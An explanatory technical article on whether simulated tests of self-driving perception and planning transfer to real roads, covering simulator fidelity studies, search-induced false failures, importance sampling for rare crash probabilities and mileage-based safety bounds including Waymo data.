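| Failures reproduce | Repeat simulated failures and passes with a real car | How often failures occur in traffic |
| Competing systems rank in the same order | Test several systems in both settings | How safe any of them is |

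Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A simulated frame may look real to a person while the detector misses the pedestrian because her rendered coat lacks the texture of cloth. The detector may find her in both the real and simulated frames but rely on her outline in the real one and the shadow at her feet in the simulated one. Even if it relies on the same evidence in both, the simulated road may have too much grip, so the car stops in time in the simulator but hits her on the real road. A simulator can also rank cars correctly while getting their failure rates badly wrong. For example, if two cars collide in 2% and 4% of simulated crossings but 10% and 20% of real ones, the first has the lower rate in both.

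### The same output from different evidence

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) examined the first three claims on one set of images. The study used 96 recorded frames from KITTI and their counterparts in Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered copy that follows the same camera path. Ten diffusion models generated new synthetic versions of each frame. Three frozen perception models (not retrained during the study) then processed the real and generated images. One predicts a steering angle, one marks the drivable area and one marks lane lines.

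Image quality was a poor predictor of output agreement. The generator whose images came closest to their Virtual KITTI targets had the lowest average overlap with the real photographs on the drivable area, 0.38. The generator with the largest pixel error, which Safaei and colleagues class as failed, had the highest, 0.58. The targets are renderings, so closeness to them doesn't measure how much the images resembled the photographs.

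To find out what a model relies on, Safaei and colleagues compute a decisive-evidence map. An optimiser changes the image as little as possible until the model's output has moved by a set amount. It minimises

(s(x′) − target)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and s the model's output. The first term moves the output towards the target, the second keeps the change small and the third discourages speckled images. The map records how much each pixel changed. If a small change to the lane markings is enough to move the steering angle, the markings light up on the map. The program then averages the real and the synthetic map onto grids of 16 by 16 cells, and the mean squared difference between the grids is the distance between the two maps.

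Agreement between outputs correlated only weakly with the distance between the evidence behind them. The rank correlations were +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines; they would be strongly negative if matching outputs implied matching evidence. In 426 of 2,880 cases (14.8%), the image and output looked faithful but the evidence had shifted. Chance alone would produce 13.5%, so apparent fidelity did not make such cases rarer.

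A control experiment supports the idea behind the map. Safaei and colleagues trained one copy of the steering model to predict the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image, and another copy to ignore the patch and use the road. The two copies' outputs matched the original model's equally well. The first copy's map concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level, and it was about twice as far from the original model's map as the second copy's map was.

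The weak correlations are less conclusive than they look. When Safaei and colleagues computed the evidence with a second method, the two methods agreed well for the drivable-area model (0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). A noisy measure correlates weakly with almost anything, so the drivable-area result is the most reliable. Outputs also agreed poorly to begin with, averaging 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 for lane lines. The images came from only three scenes, and none of the three models detects pedestrians. Safaei and colleagues recommend using the distance for screening rather than to certify safety, since a large distance is a reason to inspect a simulated pass but a small one doesn't establish that the pass is valid.

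### Taking simulated failures to a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether a simulated collision would happen to a real car, which comparing images can't show. They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a proving ground in California, in the SVL simulator. They ran Apollo 3.5, a version from January 2019, in the simulator and in a real Lincoln at the site. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian walked into the road, hesitated and walked on. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy along the same path.

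A search program ran 1,294 simulations, varying when the pedestrian started walking, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she waited. It counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre. About 2% of the runs were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues picked seven tests to run on the track and repeated each several times.

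| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the eight runs predicted to be unsafe, five (62.5%) were unsafe, and of the 15 predicted to be safe, 14 (93.3%) were safe. If the predictions were unrelated to the outcomes, the chance of finding at least five of the six unsafe runs among those eight would be below 1%. This is good evidence that the simulator was informative, but its accuracy remains uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 91% for the unsafe predictions and from 68% to almost 100% for the safe ones. Even these intervals are too narrow, because repeated runs of the same test are not independent.

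Only one test that was predicted to be safe proved unsafe on the track. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, further than in one of the clearly safe tests. On the track, one run came within 1.94 metres, while the other two stayed close to the simulated distance. Fremont and colleagues had classed the test as marginal because similar scenarios had failed. In this case, those failures were a better warning than the test's own score.

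Even when 93.3% of safe simulations are also safe on the track, most of the dangerous scenarios can be among the passes, because a simulator passes so many tests. Of the 1,294 simulations, about 26 were unsafe and 1,268 were safe. If the track rates applied to all of them, the real car would be unsafe in 16 of the 26 and in about 85 of the 1,268. These totals are illustrations, not estimates, because Fremont and colleagues deliberately chose tests close to failures.

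Fremont and colleagues attributed only one of the six unsafe runs to perception, four to planning and one to prediction. In the perception failure, Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. They diagnosed these causes from the track data, so a simulated failure with the same outcome may have had a different cause.

They also fed the timings measured on the track back into the simulator and ran each drive five times. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation in metres or seconds. The distance was 5 to 11 between real and simulated drives, and 1 to 4 between repeats of the same simulation. The simulator is deterministic, so Apollo or its connection to the simulator must have caused the differences between repeats.

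### Adding reality one part at a time

The track study compared a simulated drive with a real one, so it couldn't separate errors in the simulated images from errors in the simulated car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced one simulated part at a time. They drove a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor around indoor tracks in four set-ups:

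- In the software set-up, the simulator provides both the car's motion and its sensor data.
- In the vehicle-in-the-loop set-up, the real car moves, but its driving software receives simulated sensor data.
- In mixed reality, the real car uses its real sensors, and a program inserts simulated obstacles into their data.
- In the real set-up, the obstacles are real too.

They tested a modular system, which detects obstacles with the depth sensor, and an end-to-end network that steers from camera images. These are the failures on the courses where the set-ups gave different results:

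| System and course | Software | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, same course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A developer can't correct for the gap between simulation and reality by assuming that simulation is always too lenient or always too strict. A modular system that passed in software simulation failed half its real runs. An end-to-end network drove the real course perfectly despite failing in the same simulation, but in the unfamiliar room its simulated results were too favorable.

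To find the cause of the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The failures disappeared on the real track, so perception had caused them. The distance between the simulated and real paths also fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The simulated car had faults of its own, such as turning left on a radius of about 1 metre when the real car needed 1.8 metres. On this course, these faults mattered less than the clean depth data.

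Eight runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Eight passes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%, so the software set-up may have been less wrong than its 0 failures against 4 real ones suggests. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts on all three courses, but the light and weather are still those of the car's location. It can put a simulated pedestrian in front of a real camera, but testing with a low sun behind her requires either real low sun or simulating the sun as well.

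### Rebuilt streets and generated video

Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, used Gaussian splatting to rebuild a 450-metre residential street in Munich. This form of neural reconstruction represents the street as many soft-edged coloured blobs fitted to recorded images. CARLA simulates the car's motion and the parked vehicles, and the splatting model supplies the camera images. An end-to-end steering network drove the real street three times at 20 km/h. It also drove the rebuilt street six times, three with splatted images and three with CARLA's own images.

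Splatting reduced the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much two sets of images differ, from 245.9 to 37.7. With CARLA's images, the car left the road or crashed in every run after 20% to 23% of the route. It finished all three runs with splatted images, as the real car had, so the failures with CARLA's images were false alarms.

The simulated and real pass/fail results matched exactly, but 67.3% of the recorded points on the simulated path lay outside the driving corridor, by about half a metre on average. None of the real car's points did. On a street narrowed by parked cars, being half a metre off can mean scraping a mirror. The real car never failed, so the experiment can't show whether the tool would reproduce a real failure. Jannussi and colleagues tested their own tool on one street and call the result a preliminary validation. The tool doesn't yet rebuild moving road users,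 so it could not simulate the crossing at dusk.

Testing the fifth claim, about rankings, requires several driving systems. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) tests it for NVIDIA's generative world model OmniDreams, which generates camera video from a first frame, a text prompt and a map with boxes for the road users. Four driving models drove 501 scenes in OmniDreams and in NuRec, NVIDIA's simulator based on Gaussian splatting. The four models ranked in the same order in both simulators by their total rate of collisions and off-road driving.

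The company argues that NuRec is a strong stand-in for the real recording and that OmniDreams is therefore a faithful proxy for the road. This is weak evidence for three reasons:

- No car drove on a road, and NVIDIA made both simulators.
- Three of the four driving models are one model using four cameras, two cameras or one. More cameras should help in almost any simulator, so their order was easy to preserve. The fourth, which ranked first in both simulators, derives from OmniDreams itself.
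- The test counted incidents only while the car was within four metres of its recorded path, where NuRec's images are at their best.

The image measurements in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* are more informative. Images from NuRec and OmniDreams looked about equally realistic near the recorded path, but NuRec's got worse quickly as the car moved away from it, while those from OmniDreams stayed fairly stable. OmniDreams builds each frame on earlier ones, however, so its errors accumulate. Its distance from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second drive to 268.4 in the last five. A failure is therefore more suspect if it happens late in a generated drive (OmniDreams) or far from the recorded path in a reconstructed street (NuRec).

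### Why a search widens the gap

A tester who samples scenarios at random meets the simulator's defects about as often as they occur, whereas an optimiser is drawn to them. What the search program minimises is

simulated score = true score + simulator error

The program cannot distinguish a low value caused by a dangerous scenario from one caused by a large negative error. The more runs it does, the more likely it is to find an extreme error.

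In a hypothetical case, 1,000 of the 100,000 concrete scenarios of the crossing expose a real weakness that delays the first detection until the pedestrian is 34 metres away. In another 100, the renderer wrongly draws a reflection from the wet road across her body, and the detector never reports her. If the required detection distance is 44 metres, the real failures score −10 and those caused by the reflection score −44. One in eleven failures found by random sampling would be spurious, but a search for the lowest score would converge on the scenarios with the reflection, and all the failures it found might be spurious.

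A likelihood term doesn't solve this, because it covers rain, light and behaviour but not rendering errors, and the faulty reflection may appear in ordinary drizzle. In novelty-based searches, a rendering artefact can raise surprise scores and can also replace a real but milder failure in a cell of a MAP-Elites grid. If the artefact appears in many cells, the detector will seem to have a broad weakness when the fault is in the renderer.

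The SimFusion experiments by Sorokin and colleagues show how badly a search can go wrong in an inaccurate simulator. In one scenario, a slower vehicle cuts in front of a car driven by Autoware Mini, a compact version of Autoware. Six searches in a simple simulator, averaging about 612 runs each, produced no failure that CARLA confirmed. Searches in CARLA found about 129 failures each in half as many runs. Because the experiments used CARLA as the reference, they can't show how many of the failures found in CARLA are spurious.

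Two simulators can have high overall agreement even when few failures occur in both. Across 592 scenarios, results from the simple and detailed simulators matched in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. But most of the matching results were passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. The paper's text and its footnote conflict over whether missed failures or false alarms were more common. On either reading, at most about a quarter of the simple simulator's failures also occurred in the detailed one.

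### Rain on a slider

One advantage of catalogued conditions is that a simulated failure has a plausible cause outside the simulator. Analysts list low sun, for example, because it troubles real cameras. But the simulated sun may have little in common with the real one. If a simulator only lengthens the shadows and turns the sky orange, it produces none of the lens reflections or blooming on the CV-HAZOP checklist. The detector can then pass, and the tester can tick "low sun", without any test of those effects. Exaggerated raindrops, by contrast, lead developers to fix a weakness that may not exist.

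There is little evidence on whether simulated results hold on the road in rain, fog or low sun. None of the comparisons with real driving described above varied these conditions. OmniDreams can change the weather through its text prompt, but NVIDIA shows the results as pictures and doesn't compare a detector's errors in real and generated rain.

A list does divide the problem into parts that a tester can check separately. Fog is the easiest, because meteorologists have a standard formula for how it reduces the contrast between a dark object and the sky behind it:

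contrast at distance d = original contrast × e^(−3.9 · d / V)

V is the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, a dark board 44 metres away should keep about 18% of its contrast. If the rendered board keeps 50%, the slider marked "100 metres" is producing fog with a visibility of about 250 metres. A pass at that setting is then much weaker evidence than it seems.

Drops on a lens have no such simple formula, but a tester can spray a real lens and compare the loss of recall with the loss in simulation. Comparing losses is fairer than comparing recall, since a detector may do somewhat worse on all rendered images. If real drops reduce recall from 90% to 60% and simulated drops reduce it from 80% to 50%, the simulated drops are about right, even though both simulated figures are lower than the real ones.

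Hazard-based testing loses part of its advantage when an optimiser adjusts the sliders, as HazGT's genetic algorithm does. Simulated rain may be least realistic at the settings where it is most harmful, so the slider limits should also exclude any range where nobody has compared the simulated condition with the real one.

### Checking a failure before fixing it

The most direct way to check a simulated failure is to look for the same failure in real data. Suppose the detector misses a dark coat in drizzle at 38 metres. The tester searches recorded drives for people in dark coats at a similar distance and in similar light, and runs the detector on those frames. If it misses them too, the weakness is real. If it finds nearly all of them, the renderer is the most likely cause of the simulated failure. This check takes little effort, but it is open-loop, so it can confirm the perception error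 but not the collision. It also works worst for rare conditions, because there are few recordings of them.

If no recording matches a simulated scene, testers have to stage it. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up their track and another half-day for around 25 runs. A team can't stage every simulated failure, but it can stage a random sample. If 12 of 20 failures sampled from a set of 300 reproduce, an estimated 180 of the 300 are real, with a 95% interval from about 108 to 243. The team also has to sample scenes that passed in simulation, to find failures that the simulator missed.

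Testers can also use recorded drives to check the simulator, by rebuilding drives that the real car completed safely and running them in simulation. Any failure is then probably a false alarm, as it was on the Munich street with CARLA's images. If developers do this before starting a search, they can exclude the scenes that the simulator gets wrong.

Repeating a failed test in a second simulator is cheaper than repeating it on a track. Sorokin and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which some failures were caused by the peculiarities of one simulator, and using a group of simulators helped to identify those failures. A failure that appears in two independently built simulators is less likely to be a rendering artifact. But two simulators can share a defect, for example if neither models reflections inside the lens. Requiring both simulators to show a failure also discards real failures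 that only the better one can reproduce.

Running every scenario in both a simple and a detailed simulator takes a lot of computing time, so SimFusion chooses one simulator for each scenario during the search. It uses a classifier, trained on scenarios run in both, to predict whether the two will give the same verdict. If the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, SimFusion runs the scenario in the simple simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. Over three driving scenarios, it found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, and it needed 31% fewer detailed runs. All the failures counted were confirmed in the detailed simulator.

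For FrenetiX, most of SimFusion's gain came from having a fast simulator, and only part came from the classifier that chooses between simulators. Sorokin and colleagues also tested a version that chose the simulator at random. SimFusion averaged about 44 failures per search, 22% more than the random version, which must therefore have averaged about 36. The detailed simulator alone found 16.

Scenarios that wrongly pass in the simple simulator are a bigger concern. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of passing scenarios in the detailed simulator, where 20% failed in the emergency-braking test and 16% failed for FrenetiX. These misses matter especially for perception testing because the simple simulator in the braking test uses true object positions, so SimFusion can find a missed pedestrian only if the classifier sends the scenario to CARLA.

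## Estimating the probability of failure from tests

Even with a perfect simulator, a developer can't tell how often the car will fail in traffic just by counting test failures. That also depends on how often each scenario occurs, which a search program doesn't account for unless it is designed to.

### Failures per scenario

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the operational profile, the probability distribution over scenarios in use, to define the probability of failure per scenario (pfs). This is the chance that the ADS fails in a scenario drawn at random from the profile. If Op(x) is the probability of scenario x, then

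pfs = Σ Op(x), summed over all scenarios x in which the ADS fails

"Failure" can mean a crash, a near miss or any other event the tester chooses. Grouping the concrete scenarios by logical scenario gives a more practical version:

pfs = Σ θᵢ · Opᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the share of traffic that belongs to logical scenario i, and θᵢ is the failure rate within it.

Suppose that a low sun is directly behind a pedestrian in 0.1% of scenarios, and that the car fails in 20% of those and nowhere else. The true probability of failure (pfs) is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 0.02%. A tester who knows that low sun is dangerous includes it in 500 of 1,000 tests and sees 100 failures, a raw rate of 10%, which is 500 times the true rate.

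To correct the figure, the tester weights each test by its condition's share of traffic divided by that condition's share of the tests. A low-sun test gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and any other test gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The weights of the 100 failures add up to 0.2, and dividing by the 1,000 tests gives 0.0002 again.

None of the 500 ordinary tests failed, but they carry almost all the weight in the estimate, so a single failure among them would have raised it from 0.02% to 0.22%. A tester who concentrates on a known danger therefore gets a good estimate for that danger and a poor one for the rest of the traffic.

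### Correcting for the search

Importance sampling extends this correction to any search that draws scenarios with known probabilities. If p(x) is the probability of a scenario in traffic and q(x) the probability that the program draws it, the estimate from n tests is

pfs ≈ (1/n) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the tests that failed

*A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles* (2017) shows why this weighting works. A failing scenario x is sampled with probability q(x) and weighted by p(x)/q(x), so on average it contributes p(x), its probability in ordinary traffic.

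The method needs q to be above zero wherever a failure is possible in traffic, as *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states. Weighting cannot correct for a scenario that the program never draws. If the car also fails in fog and the tests contain no fog, the estimate stays at 0.02%.

A hazard-based tester who decides how often to use each condition knows q, the probability of selecting each condition. Novelty search, like evolutionary search, normally doesn't provide q, because its choices depend on everything in the archive.

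This complication is worth accepting because plain random sampling needs so many runs. Its relative error is about 1/√(n · pfs), so estimating a probability of one in a million to within 1% takes ten billion simulations. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to a complete driving system with deep-learning perception. In a highway scenario, this made the evaluation 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling.

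### One crash in 200 trillion drives

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) applies the method to perception errors. In the CARLA simulator, one car follows another at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind, until the front car brakes. The rear car makes an emergency stop if its detector reports a vehicle within ten metres. A run lasts five seconds and counts as a crash if the gap falls below two metres.

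A perception error model replaces the detector, a version of YOLOv3 trained on KITTI. The model is a small network that predicts the chance of detecting the other vehicle in each frame from that vehicle's type, position, rotation and visibility. Detection is the only random part of the simulation.

A second network, the sampler, sets the chance of detection at each distance between the cars. It starts close to the error model. After every batch of 100 runs, the program picks the runs that came closest to a crash and adjusts the sampler to make similar runs more likely. After ten batches, the sampler left detection almost unchanged at harmless distances and suppressed it at distances where a failure to brake would cause a crash.

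| How the program drew the detections | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| From the error model | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| With a fixed 50% chance | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| With a fixed 50% chance, more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| From the learned sampler | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed 50% chance of a miss caused the most crashes but gave a useless estimate. The runs that crashed include misses at every distance, many of which didn't contribute to the crash, so the error model gives these runs almost no probability. Importance sampling is still correct on average, but that average depends on a few heavily weighted runs that a sample of 1,000 will almost never contain. A tester could easily mistake the 748 crashes for enough data.

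The learned sampler estimates a crash probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one crash in 200 trillion drives. The standard error is 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the estimate is accurate to roughly an order of magnitude. A crash rate this low is hard to believe for any camera. The estimate depends on the error model, which does not take the previous frame into account.

An example from Innes and Ramamoorthy shows how much it matters whether misses are independent. A detector with 99% accuracy has to miss an obstacle for a full second, or 20 frames, to cause a crash. If each miss is independent, the probability of 20 misses in a row is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If the detector still misses the obstacle in 1% of frames overall, but has an 80% chance of missing it again after each miss, the probability is 0.01 × 0.8¹⁹, or about one in 7,000.

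Innes and Ramamoorthy say that their method assumes a well-calibrated error model, and that their own model leaves out weather, time of day, road reflections and phantom objects. Given one vehicle that the detector found and one that it missed, the model assigned the higher chance of detection to the found vehicle in about 78% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment convincingly shows that a sampler can find very rare failures with 1,100 simulations, but the estimated failure probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ could be wrong by many orders of magnitude for a real car.

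The later *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* also lets the sampler react to the state of the run, and reports more accurate estimates than older methods on four simulated systems. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), Innes and Ramamoorthy instead break a rare failure into a series of less rare steps, and report better results than with importance sampling. If one run in ten comes within five metres of an obstacle, one in ten of those comes within three metres, and so on for six steps, the final event has a probability of one in a million, but each step only requires estimating a probability of 10%. In their 2022 paper, they had rejected earlier splitting methods because the program had to alter and rerun many drives at every step, which takes too long with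 a slow simulator. None of these methods can correct an error model that underestimates the probability of long gaps in detection.

### What a run of passes proves

Often a tester has no failures to reweight. If the pfs is θ, the chance of passing n independent random tests is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest pfs that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

θ ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and the approximation works well once n is above about 30. After 10,000 passes, the tester can claim a pfs below 0.03%. The 500 ordinary tests in the low-sun example support only an upper limit of 0.6%, thirty times the estimate of 0.02%.

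The bound applies only if the tests are independent draws from the operational profile and the software stays the same. Ten thousand crossings on one simulated street provide much less evidence than 10,000 on different streets. The bound also doesn't apply to passes in an adversarial search, because each test depends on earlier results.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to miles on the road. Its benchmarks were the 2013 rates for all driving in the United States: 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

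| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below the benchmark, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. (The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.) The problem gets worse as cars improve, because there are fewer failures to count.

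A decade later, Waymo has almost reached the lowest mileage required for deaths, 275 million. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But the 275 million figure assumes that nobody dies. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports one death in NHTSA's records from June 2025 to May 2026, after a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. Waymo's car may not have been at fault, but the benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

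For injuries, the mileage argument has become much easier to answer. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in comparable places. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles and found an injury crash rate 81% below that of human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which companies don't have to report.

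A simulator can accumulate the miles faster. A thousand machines running in real time would cover 275 million miles at 25 mph in about fifteen months. The result would be an upper limit on the simulated car's failure rate, and applying it to the real car requires evidence of how closely the simulator matches real driving.

### Testing and then repairing

Developers also test to find and fix faults, and searched tests might be better for that even if they are worse for estimating risk. Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches with a model from software engineering. In its simplest form, the software has one fault, which causes failures in a share q of traffic. If any test reveals the fault, the developer removes it completely and the pfs drops to zero.

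The chance that t random tests all miss the fault is (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected pfs afterwards is

q(1 − q)ᵗ

In directed testing, where the tester or a search program chooses the scenarios, each test has some other chance d of revealing the fault. The expected pfs is then

q(1 − d)ᵗ

The q in front remains because the choice of tests doesn't affect how often the fault causes failures in traffic. With q = 0.0001 and 10,000 tests, the results depend heavily on d.

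| Tests | Chance of missing the fault | Expected pfs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random | 37% | 0.000037 |
| 10,000 directed, d = 0.001 | 0.005% | 0.0000000045 |
| 10,000 directed, d = 0.00001 | 90% | 0.00009 |
| 5,000 of each, d = 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.0000004 |
| 5,000 of each, d = 0.00001 | 58% | 0.000058 |

Directed testing does better whenever d is greater than q. But d can be lower than q if the search is aimed at the wrong conditions. For example, a search that pushes the rain to its maximum will rarely reach a fault that appears only in sunshine. The developer doesn't know q or d in advance, because that would require knowing the fault. Splitting the budget between the two methods limits the harm from a badly aimed search, but gives a worse result when the search is good.

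A tester can also use the model to compare testing every category equally with testing in proportion to traffic. Suppose a fault affects 1% of the scenarios in one of 70 categories, and the tester divides 10,000 tests equally. That category gets about 143 tests, so the tester would miss the fault 24% of the time. Testing in proportion to traffic would miss it 90% of the time if the category makes up 0.1% of traffic, but less than once in 20,000 attempts if it makes up 10%.

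The number of faults found is also a poor guide to the probability of failure, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems by Adams, who found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Fixing a hundred of them prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single five-year bug. An adversarial search that finds a hundred rare failures may therefore improve safety less than a random test that finds one common failure.

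Rare faults still matter in a large fleet. Clubic reports that Waymo has more than 4,000 cars. If 4,000 cars ran continuously, a 5,000-year bug would cause a failure about every fifteen months. A developer might reasonably fix that bug before a five-year bug if it kills a pedestrian and the five-year bug makes the car hesitate at a green light. Both count as one failure in the pfs, so testers need to calculate it separately for each level of severity.

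The assumption of a perfect repair favours both kinds of testing, because a new version can fix one fault and introduce another. This happened in the DreamTest experiments, where the DonkeyCar agent failed hundreds of tracks that earlier versions had passed.

### Five hundred road scenarios

To use simulated tests in an estimate of risk, a developer needs to know whether the pfs in the simulator is close to the pfs on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity. A simulator meets it if the simulated estimate θ̂ₛ and the road estimate θ̂ᵣ are close enough with high enough probability:

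P(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α

The tester chooses the tolerance ε and the permitted risk of error α. In the example, ε is 0.02 (two percentage points), α is 0.05, and a failure is a near miss. On the road, the car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios sampled from the operational profile (3.4%), compared with 45 in 2,000 comparable scenarios in simulation (2.25%).

The variance of an estimated rate is about θ(1 − θ)/n, which is 6.57 × 10⁻⁵ for the road and 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ for the simulator. The variances add, so the difference of −0.0115 has a standard deviation of about 0.0088. Under a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, the probability that the difference lies between −0.02 and +0.02 is 0.83, so the simulator fails the requirement of 0.95.

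The road sample accounts for 86% of the total variance, so extra simulation reduces it very little. The same formula gives the effect of more data if both rates stay the same.

| Road scenarios | Simulated scenarios | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 0.834 |
| 500 | 4,000 | 0.843 |
| 500 | Unlimited | 0.853 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.948 |

Zhao and colleagues continue the example by doubling the simulated runs to 4,000, which raises the probability to 0.91. Most of that increase occurs because the new runs had more near misses, which brought the total to 102 and the simulated rate closer to 3.4%. The developer then improves the simulator, sees 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, and just passes.

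This last step is risky with such a small road sample. If the true road rate were 2.25%, 500 scenarios would still produce 17 or more near misses about 6% of the time. The original simulator would then have been right, and the developer would have made it less accurate by adjusting it to match the sample.

After the simulator passes, Zhao and colleagues run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a failure rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from about 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval applies only to the simulated car. The interval from the 500 road scenarios is 1.8% to 5.0%, and more simulations do not narrow it.

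The measure works worst for rare failures, which are the ones that matter most. If the true pfs is 0.0001, 500 road scenarios will contain no failure about 95% of the time. A simulator in which the car never fails would then match the road results perfectly, and a tolerance of 0.02 would be 200 times the true pfs. The two failure rates can also match when the failures themselves are entirely different. Zhao and colleagues add that a simulator that misses hazards is more dangerous than one that adds false ones, but the formula treats both errors alike. They therefore recommend combining the measure with evidence about the simulator's physics and how carefully its developers built it. A failed check is a good reason to distrust either the simulator or the road sample, but a pass is fairly weak evidence that the simulator is accurate.

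### When the traffic or the software changes

The operational profile is an estimate, and errors in it cause errors in the pfs. If low sun behind a pedestrian occurs in 0.3% of scenarios instead of 0.1%, the pfs in the first example triples to 0.06%, even though the test results are the same. The frequencies of rare conditions are the hardest to measure because a few hundred recorded drives may contain none of them.

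Profiles also change as a service grows. In a June 2026 safety update, Waymo said its operating environment had "changed substantially" since the previous analysis, with airport trips, a larger San Francisco Bay Area service and more driving in Atlanta, and reported that its safety performance held up. Results can still differ a lot between places, so an average over the four cities in the IIHS study would be a poor forecast for another city. In that study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small.

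With the version of the pfs formula that uses logical scenarios, a developer who knows the failure rate θᵢ in each scenario can insert a new city's shares Opᵢ without repeating the tests. If the shares are uncertain, the developer can calculate the pfs for the worst plausible mix. Both calculations assume that a logical scenario contains the same kind of driving in both cities. The failure rate for "pedestrian crossing at dusk" measured in Phoenix would be a poor estimate of the rate in a city with snow on the ground.

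Reweighting can't correct for roads missing from the data. Waymo's comparison with human drivers, for example, leaves out freeways. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, the company paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites, although NHTSA's data showed no such incidents in Phoenix. Counting the crashes in those data would not have revealed the problem.

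Software updates cause a different problem, because a passed test counts only for the version tested. Strictly speaking, the n in the zero-failure bound resets to zero after every update, so a developer who releases new software each month could never accumulate 275 million miles on one version. Combining miles across versions assumes that no update made the car worse.

After an update, a developer can still use evidence from the old version by arguing explicitly that the new version is no worse. Suppose that earlier tests make the developer 95% sure that the old version's pfs is below 0.0003, and that a comparison of the two versions makes the developer 95% sure that the new one is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 10%, so the developer can be at least 90% sure that the new version's pfs is also below 0.0003. Each further update supported by a comparison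 with 95% confidence lowers the developer's overall confidence by up to another five percentage points.

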